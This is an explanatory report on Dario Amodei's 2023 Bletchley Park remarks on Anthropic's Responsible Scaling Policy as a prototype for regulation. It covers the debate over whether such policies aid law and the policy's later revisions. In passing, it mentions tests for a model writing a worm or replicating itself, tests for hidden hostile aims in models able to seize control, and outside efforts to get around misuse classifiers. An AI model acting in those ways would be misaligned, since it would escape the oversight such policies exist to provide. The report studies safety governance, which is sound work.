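# Dario Amodei's 2023 Bletchley Park remarks on responsible scaling policies as a prototype for regulation

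## What Amodei said at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a summit of governments and technology firms that his company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. The policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. Supporters and critics have since disagreed about whether a policy that the company can rewrite is a suitable model for law, and whether governments have put the substance of such policies into law or only their form.

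### The summit and the policy

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a former stately home near London. About 150 people took part, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The guest list in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 27 governments besides the host, including the United States and China, as well as universities, campaign groups and most of the large AI developers. The countries present issued the Bletchley Declaration, a broad statement on the benefits and risks of AI. Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals.

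In September the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, five days before the summit opened. The same day, the UK Government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which covers nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". That section suggests that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The paper was voluntary guidance, but it meant that the summit's hosts had already listed the main mechanism of Amodei's policy as good practice when he spoke.

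Anthropic had issued version 1.0 of its RSP on 19 September. Anthropic (2023) credited the framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can safely handle with its current protections, and when further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous. "Scaling" here means making models more capable through more computing power or better methods. Anthropic limited its version to catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

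### Why the safeguards are conditional

Amodei's remarks ran to about 1,100 words and began with the difficulty of predicting what AI models will be able to do. He argued that AI's overall progress is predictable because it follows the amount of available computation, which he said was growing eightfold a year. He thought this growth was unlikely to slow in the next few years. But he said nobody can confidently predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, including dangerous ones such as the ability to construct biological weapons. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost or supersonic speed.

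The policy ties safeguards to a dangerous skill itself because companies don't know when the skill will arrive. If a company knew the year, it could set a deadline for the safeguards. Since it doesn't, someone has to keep checking for the skill.

Amodei described two components of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The first is a ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which is an if-then commitment: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. The second is frequent testing for those capabilities as the computation behind the models grows, so that the company does not create a dangerous ability without knowing it.

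Amodei gave no testing interval, but in its written policy Anthropic committed to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts gains from better training methods. It also committed to test every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training. The tests include a safety buffer, so that a model should trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model would trigger the test at 1 unit and become dangerous at 6, then in the worst case one round of testing falls just below 1 unit and finds nothing, and the next falls just below 4. The model then triggers the test, and its effective compute would still have to grow by about half to reach the danger point. This assumes that testers can bring out everything a model is able to do, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound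 on a model's capabilities.

### The four levels

The levels borrow loosely from the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous pathogens. In Amodei's description of the levels below, model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a system misbehave.

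| Level | What places a model there | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Little or no risk, as with a specialised chess program | None mentioned |
| ASL-2 | Many present-day risks, but no ability that could lead to catastrophe in fields like biology or chemistry; the level of models in late 2023 | Current best practice, including model cards (published descriptions of a model), external red-teaming and strong security |
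| ASL-3 | Operational usefulness for catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials, as experts in those fields define it and compared with existing means | Security that keeps non-state actors from stealing the weights and costs states significant effort; deployed versions that never give out such information, even to world experts working with AI engineers |
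| ASL-4 | Autonomy at a near-human level, or a position as the world's main source of at least one serious global security threat | Not yet defined; probably an understanding of the model's inner workings detailed enough to make an "affirmative case" that it is safe |

Amodei offered only a rough idea of ASL-4 and said that it must have a rigorous definition by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. Anthropic admitted in its written policy that the analogy with biosafety fails here, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs describe systems that nobody has built. Part of ASL-3 required that a model with dangerous knowledge never release it, even under expert attack. Amodei said that this would take research breakthroughs, though he called it a necessary condition of safety.

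He also simplified the policy by mentioning autonomy only at ASL-4. In version 1.0, a model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs of an ability to replicate itself. Anthropic would judge this by whether the model passed at least half of a set of practical tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass.

### A worked case: help with a biological weapon

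If Anthropic tested a model partway through training and found it operationally useful to someone making a biological weapon, Amodei said these steps would follow.

1. The finding places the model at ASL-3, because operational usefulness of this kind is the definition of the level.
2. Anthropic holds the model back from release and stops training more powerful ones.
3. It raises its security until non-state actors cannot steal the weights and a state would have to expend significant effort to do so.
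4. Weapons experts and AI engineers attack the version meant for release. If they extract the dangerous information, the model stays unreleased.
5. Anthropic completes its definition of ASL-4, if it has not already done so, so that it knows what to test for next. Once the safeguards work, release and training can go ahead.

The written policy sets separate conditions for training and release, which Amodei combined. A company must have adequate security to continue training a model, and the model must pass red-teaming before release. A company with strong security but weak filters could therefore continue training its model but not sell access to it. METR made the same distinction in its own biological-weapon example, and added that a developer without reliable filters should not use the model internally either.

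Anthropic also planned for results that are less clear than the one supposed here, and it makes the judgement itself in each case. If a model triggers a test and the security measures already exist, training continues with those measures switched on. If they do not exist, training pauses while the company works out whether the test was too cautious. If it was, Anthropic writes a new test and amends the policy before resuming. If the model is close to the next level, training waits for the security measures. If the model has already passed the threshold, the company locks down the weights at once and its leaders decide whether the danger is great enough to delete them. The case supposed above is of this last kind, since the buffer should have set off a warning before the model became useful to a weapon-maker.

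### Advice to other companies

Amodei then offered three lessons to companies writing their own policies. The first was that senior people have to do the work. For three months, he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP, writing several drafts from scratch and devising the ASL system himself, and a co-founder had spent half their time on it. He thought this showed employees that leadership was serious.

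He also advised companies to turn safeguards into product and research requirements, so that a missed safety deadline delays training and product launches just as a missed engineering deadline would. He said Anthropic's teams for security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) had to hire fast to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 in time.

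Amodei's last lesson was about accountability. The RSP was a formal directive of Anthropic's board, which was ultimately accountable to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Amodei described as an external panel of experts with no financial stake in the company. An officer already oversaw compliance and reported to the Trust, and Anthropic would add a whistleblower policy before ASL-3. Under version 1.0, the board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent. No public authority was involved, and Amodei expected stronger forms of accountability to become necessary as the risks grew.

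### "Prototype" and "race to the top"

Amodei left regulation to the final paragraph. Responsible scaling policies, he said, were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He at once limited what he meant by the word. He was not asking lawmakers to write Anthropic's policy into statute, because it was a first attempt at a difficult problem and almost certainly imperfect. (The company has revised it many times since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.)

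Amodei proposed that companies put their responsible scaling policies into practice, learn from the experience and improve the general idea. In parallel, governments would take the best elements of each company's policy, not just Anthropic's, and turn them into testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight. They would not need to wait for the companies to finish experimenting.

In his proposal for governments, Amodei spoke of testing and auditing but did not say whether the law should ever oblige a company to stop. Yet in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the UK request, Anthropic had called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. Amodei also did not say who would set the thresholds or what penalty would follow a breach. His remarks are consistent with a statute that makes developers test their models and submit to audits, and also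 with one that lets a regulator halt a training run. Much of the later disagreement over whether governments have followed the prototype stems from this ambiguity.

With this disclaimer, Amodei addressed a concern that others had already raised. On 26 October, six days before the summit, ARC Evals (now METR) edited its page on such policies to say that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, after readers worried that people would take them for one. The page describes voluntary policies as a testbed for later rules, and ARC Evals expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), published on 5 November, again offered the RSP as a prototype and "not as an alternative to regulation".

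Amodei closed by calling for a "race to the top", in which companies and countries would build on each other's ideas. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, where competitors cut corners on safety to get ahead. Anthropic (2023) had explained the mechanism when it announced the policy. A developer that has promised to pause must solve the safety problems of one level before it can train models for the next, which gives it a commercial reason to solve them. If all the leading developers made the same promise, competition would drive safety research. Version 1.0 of the policy also guards against a race to the bottom. Anthropic measures a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, excluding rival language models, so that it cannot use a competitor's dangerous release to justify its own.

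The mechanism works only if other developers join. A week before the summit, Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, said he hoped competitors would embrace similar policies, as reported in City A.M.'s *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety*. ARC Evals had warned that cautious developers might otherwise slow down while incautious ones pressed ahead, and version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy included an escape clause for an extreme emergency of that sort.

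Other participants at Bletchley Park also saw company policies as a starting point. Donelan chaired a roundtable on responsible scaling on 1 November. Its summary, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), calls company policies "just the baseline" and says that governments still need to set standards and regulate. The summary calls for better company policies within months, whereas several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course".

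## The arguments for and against a company policy as a draft for law

People who work on AI risk had been arguing about responsible scaling policies for several weeks when Amodei spoke. Nearly all agreed that voluntary policies would not be enough, but they disagreed about whether such a policy makes good law more likely or gives governments an excuse to settle for less.

### How a company policy might become law

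Paul Christiano, whose work had shaped the idea, expected voluntary policies to fall short because some developers would never adopt one and nobody would properly oversee those that did. He also thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. But he agreed with Anthropic that a promise to pause gives a company a reason to build its protections quickly, and he thought it made a pause more likely if those protections weren't ready. He guessed that a very good policy, well carried out, could cut the risk of catastrophe by a factor of ten, though he offered no calculation.

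Christiano also thought that company policies would help lawmakers. Officials could cite existing practice to justify a rule, and developers would already have some of the procedures and experience needed to comply. He said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he believed they made regulation harder. His support therefore depended partly on a political prediction. He admitted that he was no expert in politics and relied on his impression that people with more policy experience broadly agreed with him.

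Evan Hubinger set out the route to law in the most detail. He was a research scientist at Anthropic and had taken part in drafting its RSP, as he disclosed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Hubinger welcomed the public pressure but complained that pause advocates had no concrete policy. Anyone who wants a pause, he argued, must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into scaling policies. He offered this sequence as one way things could go well:

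1. AI companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet certain safety targets.
2. Governments use these promises as the basis for binding regulation.
3. Researchers learn to test whether they understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden hostile aims.
4. Governments make that test compulsory for any model that might be able to seize control from people.
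5. Companies either pass the test or stop scaling until they can.

Hubinger was very worried that any of these steps could fail, and especially that governments might not make the test compulsory once it existed. The third step also needs a scientific advance that nobody can schedule. If the research fails, the last step becomes an indefinite ban on larger models, roughly what the pause advocates wanted, but only if governments have already made the rules firm enough to withstand the companies' objections.

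Amodei began with companies for two reasons. Companies give up future gains more readily than present ones, so they will accept strict conditions on models they haven't built yet. And once most of an industry has accepted a safety standard, lawmakers can easily justify imposing it on the rest.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, defended the policies as a compromise. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, and he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if the decision were his alone, the world would pause now. But many people would reject an immediate pause because they think the risks are far-fetched, expect researchers to solve the problems in time, or care more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. They might still agree that certain test results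 would justify a pause. Karnofsky thought this agreement was the most valuable step, because people could tighten the conditions later.

Karnofsky's and Hubinger's ties to Anthropic don't make their reasoning wrong, and readers can check most of it themselves. The ties matter more where the case depends on trusting the company to follow its policy.

### The risk of settling for less

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, thought the policies could do harm even if they improved on existing practice. He argued that political attention is limited and that the UK government was looking for something substantial to show its voters. A weak industry proposal might use up that attention and leave the world worse off than if safety advocates had united behind something stronger. He also objected that an RSP lets a developer keep going until tests reveal a danger. He wanted developers to show that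 a model was safe before they could proceed.

Karnofsky had acknowledged that governments might refrain from regulating or might just copy company policies into law, but he considered the risk fairly low. He expected officials to treat the industry's policy as a minimum if the public wants much tougher rules, and he thought that otherwise an industry standard that includes conditional pauses would be much better than nothing. This reply rests on the assumption that what companies publish doesn't affect public demand for tougher rules, whereas Wasil feared that a reassuring policy would reduce it.

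Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted limits on training that were outside companies' control. He pointed out that a company that pauses "until" it believes its models are safe faces the same competitive pressure to end the pause early as it did to scale. He wanted developers to prove safety to an outside body before scaling further, and he thought nobody should presume that a pause would be temporary.

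The supporters were closer to this position than one might think from the argument. Hubinger also wanted compulsory rules that were stronger than the companies' own. Christiano thought a competent government would regulate immediately and might require better protection before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones. He had doubts about a pause limited to Western countries, because manufacturers would keep producing AI chips, so progress could be faster when the pause ended, and development might move to countries with laxer rules. Karnofsky thought a US moratorium with broad public support would probably be good, but he opposed one based on executive orders that the next administration would probably cancel.

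Supporters and critics also disagreed about how many chances lawmakers would get. One supporter argued that AI's growing economic importance would keep creating opportunities to legislate, so an imperfect first law could lead to a better one. Simeon Campos, the founder of the AI risk-management group SaferAI, thought dangerous models might arrive before governments could revise their rules, which would make the first law far more important than the process of improving it.

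Amodei's remarks eased some of these worries. The philosopher Toby Ord called them a very helpful clarification. He said much of the criticism had assumed that RSPs were substitutes for regulation, in which case they could be empty promises, and that the case for them as prototypes was much stronger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the statement "a huge step in the right direction". He wanted Anthropic to say the same in the policy and in all its dealings with governments, because he thought some promoters of RSPs had portrayed people who wanted stronger action as extreme.

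A commenter on the published remarks objected that companies could compete to develop the best safety measures and still race to build ever more powerful AI. The commenter wanted Amodei to support international coordination to end that race. Amodei's disclaimer also could not determine how governments would use the policy.

### The name and the promise

Other critics thought the name would mislead people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, discussed it with another researcher in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). He argued that the name implies that scaling can be done responsibly, that developers should keep scaling by default, and that the speed of scaling matters most. He proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. Companies would state when they would stop and when they would resume, and outsiders could criticise the conditions.

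The other researcher agreed that this was a better name but thought the existing one did little harm. Christiano also conceded that the name might be wrong, and found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of human extinction is not "responsible". A written policy gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute and employees a text to cite when they object to a decision.

Habryka's larger concern was that a policy can either describe what a company expects to do or bind it to do something. If breaking a promise would hurt the company, it has an incentive to promise little. He thought this explained why Anthropic had put off writing the rules for ASL-4, the level at which models might act autonomously, and he called the missing rules an IOU. The other researcher put the chance at about 60% that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and fairly specific safeguards within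 two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed, but the remaining 40% worried him because Anthropic would then have won the support of safety advocates with a promise it never fulfilled, and many of those advocates might by then depend on AI companies for their careers.

The other researcher later became more cynical, and wrote when reviewing the conversation that companies probably won't pause unilaterally, so voluntary policies have to work by building consensus or encouraging work on safeguards. The researcher also doubted that companies would commit in advance to tests they could not game, and thought it more promising for them to commit to letting an outside party review all the evidence and publish its own judgement of the risk.

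Critics and supporters disagreed about whether Anthropic had promised to pause at all. Wasil complained that the company had not made clear when it would pause. A defender responded by quoting the policy, in which Anthropic promises to pause whenever it cannot meet the safeguards for a model's level. Habryka replied that these conditions wouldn't stop training in practice, because Anthropic needed only better security to continue training an ASL-3 model and could install that whenever it chose. In his view, no finding about the model's behaviour would be enough to halt training.

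Mowshowitz drew the same distinction and said Anthropic's policy was closer to a responsible deployment policy than a responsible scaling policy. He thought secure weights were not enough to justify training the most capable systems, because a model might do harm during training or through the staff who read its outputs.

The defender was right that the text contained a condition for stopping, since Anthropic had to define ASL-4 before it could scale past ASL-3. But how much this condition restrained the company depended on that definition, which the company would write itself and had not yet written.

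Mowshowitz read the policy as if he did not trust Anthropic, because he reasoned that other companies or a regulator might adopt the same text. He singled out the rule that lets Anthropic disregard a triggered test if it judges the test too cautious. The tests are crude, so an honest developer needs some such rule and might otherwise avoid running tests that could be triggered, but a reckless developer could use the rule to dismiss every result. A law modelled on the policy would have to let someone other than the developer decide when to disregard a test.

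### Thresholds without a stated level of risk

Campos made the most technical criticism. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries and about ten months working on AI standards. In his account, ordinary risk management begins by defining how much risk is acceptable, stated as a probability and a severity. The organisation then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and reduces it until it falls below the limit. Finally, it monitors the results and reports them to the people exposed.

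Campos argued that Anthropic had skipped the first of these steps. It named capabilities that would trigger safeguards but did not say what chance of catastrophe it would tolerate. For example, its policy described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, an enormous difference when the outcome is a catastrophe. If the event then happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

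Campos made the same point about a proposed threshold for biological weapons. A model would reach it if it let most people with a life-sciences degree do about as well as specialists with doctorates. He asked whether it would be acceptable for the model to help only a tenth of those graduates. That question can't be answered without a stated level of acceptable risk.

Campos also found no thorough process for discovering risks the company had not thought of, and he objected to the escape clause. He thought these flaws made the name misleading. He also thought policymakers would struggle to tell a strict version of the framework from a weak one, because nobody had quantified the details that separated them, and he expected companies to lobby for the weak version. He suggested calling the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and attaching a statement that governments should not use them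 as public policy. He would have supported a law based on an extremely ambitious version of the framework.

The supporter who expected further chances to legislate replied that this criticism missed the real disagreement, which was over whether the existing policies would lead to better regulation, since everyone accepted that they were insufficient. That is a fair reply to a critic of Anthropic's first draft, but a less convincing defence of using the policy as a prototype for law, because lawmakers who copy a framework may also copy what it leaves out.

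Four months after the summit, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reached a similar view of the thresholds by a different method. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's RSP with the UK government's guidance on responsible capability scaling. Four researchers each picked six practices from the guidance that they considered essential to any such policy. They kept the eight that at least half of them had picked, then merged two that dealt with thresholds, which left seven. They judged the RSP against these seven in words rather than scores.

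They called the policy a "compelling and brave first step". They praised Anthropic for planning financially and practically for a pause, for combining forecasts with tests, and for setting some safeguards as results to achieve and not merely procedures to follow. They found these main shortfalls:

| Practice in the UK guidance | Shortfall in Anthropic's policy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Define risk thresholds | Terms such as a "substantial" increase in risk are too vague for outsiders to verify | State an absolute level of risk, separately for each kind of danger |
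| Inform governments | Anthropic mentions consulting them only if it wants to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency | Alert the authorities when a model crosses a set threshold, such as ASL-3 |
| Allow outside verification | External audits begin only at ASL-4 | Have outsiders check both the test methods and the individual results by ASL-3 |
| Monitor models after release | Mostly automated detection | Add human monitoring, as large companies do for cybersecurity |

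Anderson-Samways and colleagues looked to other industries for an example of an absolute threshold. A survey of safety standards had found that the highest tolerated frequency for an accident killing at least 1,000 people ranged from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. They tentatively suggested setting the ASL-4 threshold within this range and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower.

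Anthropic's provisional threshold for ASL-4 misuse was much looser. It required AI to have become the main source of a major threat, which the researchers took to mean that the risk from AI equalled the risk from everything else. One estimate put the chance of a biological attack that killed more than 1,000 people, without the use of AI, at above 1% a year. On that estimate, a model would not count as ASL-4 until it added about 1% a year, a hundred times the most lenient limit in the survey. If other advances raised the background risk to 10% a year, the threshold would rise to 10% too.

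These figures describe the danger before any safeguards are applied. They suggest that Anthropic's ASL-4 safeguards would begin too late, not that the company was prepared to accept a 1% annual chance of disaster. The numbers are also very uncertain, and the researchers recommended using qualitative thresholds as well because some risks are hard to measure. They wanted a government agency or an industry body to set the final standard, which fits Amodei's plan for governments to improve on the companies' first attempts.

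### Scoring the later frameworks

By 2025, many more companies had published frontier safety frameworks, so researchers could check whether they had corrected the faults Campos described. SaferAI assessed twelve of these frameworks in a study first published in December 2025 and later revised. It used 65 criteria, grouped under four equally weighted headings. SaferAI scored each criterion from 0%, if the company did not mention the practice, to 100%, if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the headings and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency.

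The table gives the results for five leading developers, followed by the median for all twelve companies. The last row shows the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice in the group for every criterion.

| | Finding risks | Setting limits and measures | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
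| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No company stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, the omission Campos had put first in 2023. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Anthropic and three other companies shared the highest score, 50%, on the criterion about halting development when safeguards are inadequate.

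The low totals are weaker evidence for Campos than they first appear. SaferAI is his own organisation, and it took the criteria from a framework he had written as lead author, so a company that rejects his view of risk management will score badly. SaferAI described the criteria as aspirational. It also assessed only what companies had written, so a careful company with a brief policy could score worse than a careless one with a detailed policy. It had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. But none of the twelve frameworks stated an acceptable probability of disaster, which anyone can check.

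Supporters can also take some encouragement from the scores. Anthropic, which published the first such policy, scored slightly higher than the others, and companies could triple the median score by copying one another's best practices. Amodei hoped a race to the top would produce this kind of improvement, but it had not happened by 2025, and some companies had weakened their policies. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced several commitments about what it "would" do with statements about what it "may" do. Google DeepMind removed numerical benchmarks from some of its thresholds in the version it issued that September. These revisions did not provide the evidence Campos had asked for in 2023 that voluntary standards become more ambitious within a few years.

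### Where the sides part

Both sides wanted law, and both saw faults in Anthropic's first policy. They disagreed first about whether a company that writes such a policy will keep to it when doing so becomes expensive. Christiano's main concern was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out. Campos, judging by the companies' record, did not expect them to adopt ambitious policies without government intervention.

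Hubinger and Karnofsky thought that voluntary commitments would make it easier for governments to adopt the substance of the policies, meaning conditions that can stop a company from training or releasing a model. Wasil and Campos feared that governments would adopt the framework without those conditions. If governments do adopt the conditions, it will matter less whether Anthropic keeps its word, because the law will bind it. Until then, the conditions depend on the company's willingness to follow them.

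## Whether Anthropic kept to the policy it offered as a model

Anthropic first had to act on the policy's conditions in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections Amodei had described for a model that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The company had not established that any of its models could do this, but it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Given that doubt, the version of the policy then in force required it to act as though a model had crossed the threshold.

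Anthropic had adopted this rule in version 2.0 in October 2024. Version 1.0 relied on tests chosen in advance. Under the new version, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and apply the stronger safeguards if they could not. This moved the burden of proof towards the developer, as Wasil had wanted. Anthropic loosened other rules at the same time, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic let improvements made after the main training accumulate for six months before a full test, instead of three. It dropped the sixfold safety buffer because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. Early signs that a model could replicate itself no longer triggered ASL-3 and led only to more testing and faster preparation.

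### ASL-3 in practice

To prevent misuse, Anthropic installed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block those that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and exempted some trusted users from them. To protect its model weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy such large files.

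Holden Karnofsky, who had defended the policies in 2023 from outside the company, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. He counts the resistance to misuse as a partial success. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, and many departments had to cooperate. Engineers built the classifiers into the company's products, staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and partners that host the models had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a policy much like the RSP, though he is unsure the result was worth the effort. His account supports Amodei's advice at Bletchley Park to make safeguards a product requirement.

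Karnofsky thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security work faster, but he worries that the focus on model weights drew effort away from ordinary improvements across the company. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic in the time available.

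Anthropic adopted the less demanding reading in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. This version excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. Previously, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a flaw in the filters was more likely to lead to this than a theft. It also argued that few employees were capable of stealing the weights.

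That is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic made it the same month it had to meet the standard. Karnofsky thinks the company would probably have met the lower standard even without its new limits on outgoing data. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic corrected a badly drafted requirement or relaxed one it was about to miss.

An earlier change departed more clearly from what Amodei had told the summit. He had said that ASL-4 must have a rigorous definition by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. In March 2025 the company dropped that commitment in version 2.1, because it had found that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. By May it had described the abilities it expected would require ASL-4 protections, including substantial help to a state's weapons programme, but it had left the protections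 for a future update that never came. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. Habryka had called these rules an IOU in 2023, and the company wrote only the half that described the abilities.

### How the escape clause widened

Amodei described the promise to pause without mentioning any exceptions. The written policy had an exception from the start, and Anthropic later made that exception much broader.

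| Text | When a developer may proceed without the safeguards | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 proposal | Other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and the developer has exhausted other ways to prevent it, including lobbying for regulation | Tell employees, the board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe, and seek immediate limits on all developers |
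| RSP version 1.0 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, where AI would help in defence | Consult governments |
| RSP version 2.2 | A competitor has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world, so that Anthropic would add little to the risk | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |

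The condition in version 1.0 was close to a wartime exception. The later condition covers an ordinary result of competition, because one careless company among the leading developers is enough to meet it. Anthropic put the later condition in a footnote to the rules on changing the policy.

Amodei simplified several parts of the policy in his short speech, so the omission may not have been deliberate. But he was presenting the policy to governments as a prototype, and the rule he described was stricter than the one Anthropic had written.

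### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group. It moved stronger measures, including security that can resist well-resourced attackers, to the second group and said it could not commit to them alone. It also removed the description of the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

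Anthropic added two kinds of document, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explaining whether their benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, such as developing an automated method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

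Anthropic would now respond differently to the biological-weapon case that Amodei described in 2023. If it found that a model could help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, it would apply its ASL-3 protections and describe the remaining risk in a Risk Report. If the model could help an expert team create something far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic would extend those protections to more uses and share the most worrying routes to such a weapon with policymakers. It would also recommend that every developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups could not misuse or steal such a model. But Anthropic would no longer have to stop training until it could make that argument itself.

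Anthropic's first reason for the change was that careful developers might stop while others continued, a problem ARC Evals had warned of in 2023. Anthropic argued that a developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it stopped alone. The company also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without government help. It cited a report in which the RAND research institute judged security against the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible".

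Another reason was that Anthropic found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The doubt was enough to justify the company's own precautions, but it didn't have the evidence it had hoped to use to persuade governments and competitors to act when a model crossed a threshold.

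Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also argued that declaring a model had reached the next level would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account nevertheless supports Mowshowitz's concern in 2023 about rules that let a developer overrule its own tests. Version 3.0 relieves the pressure on those judgements by no longer forcing Anthropic to slow down or pause when a model reaches the next level.

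### The dispute over the promise to pause

Jared Kaplan, who had hoped in 2023 that competitors would adopt similar policies, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors continued. Karnofsky went further and said that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim of responsible scaling policies. He described the old promise as "implied" and regretted that the first version had given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

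Version 2.2 of the policy stated explicitly that Anthropic "will pause training" if a new model was as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not yet ready. Anthropic never had to pause, because it judged its safeguards adequate in time. For the higher levels, the promise to pause rested on the general commitment at the front of the document and was subject to the escape clause.

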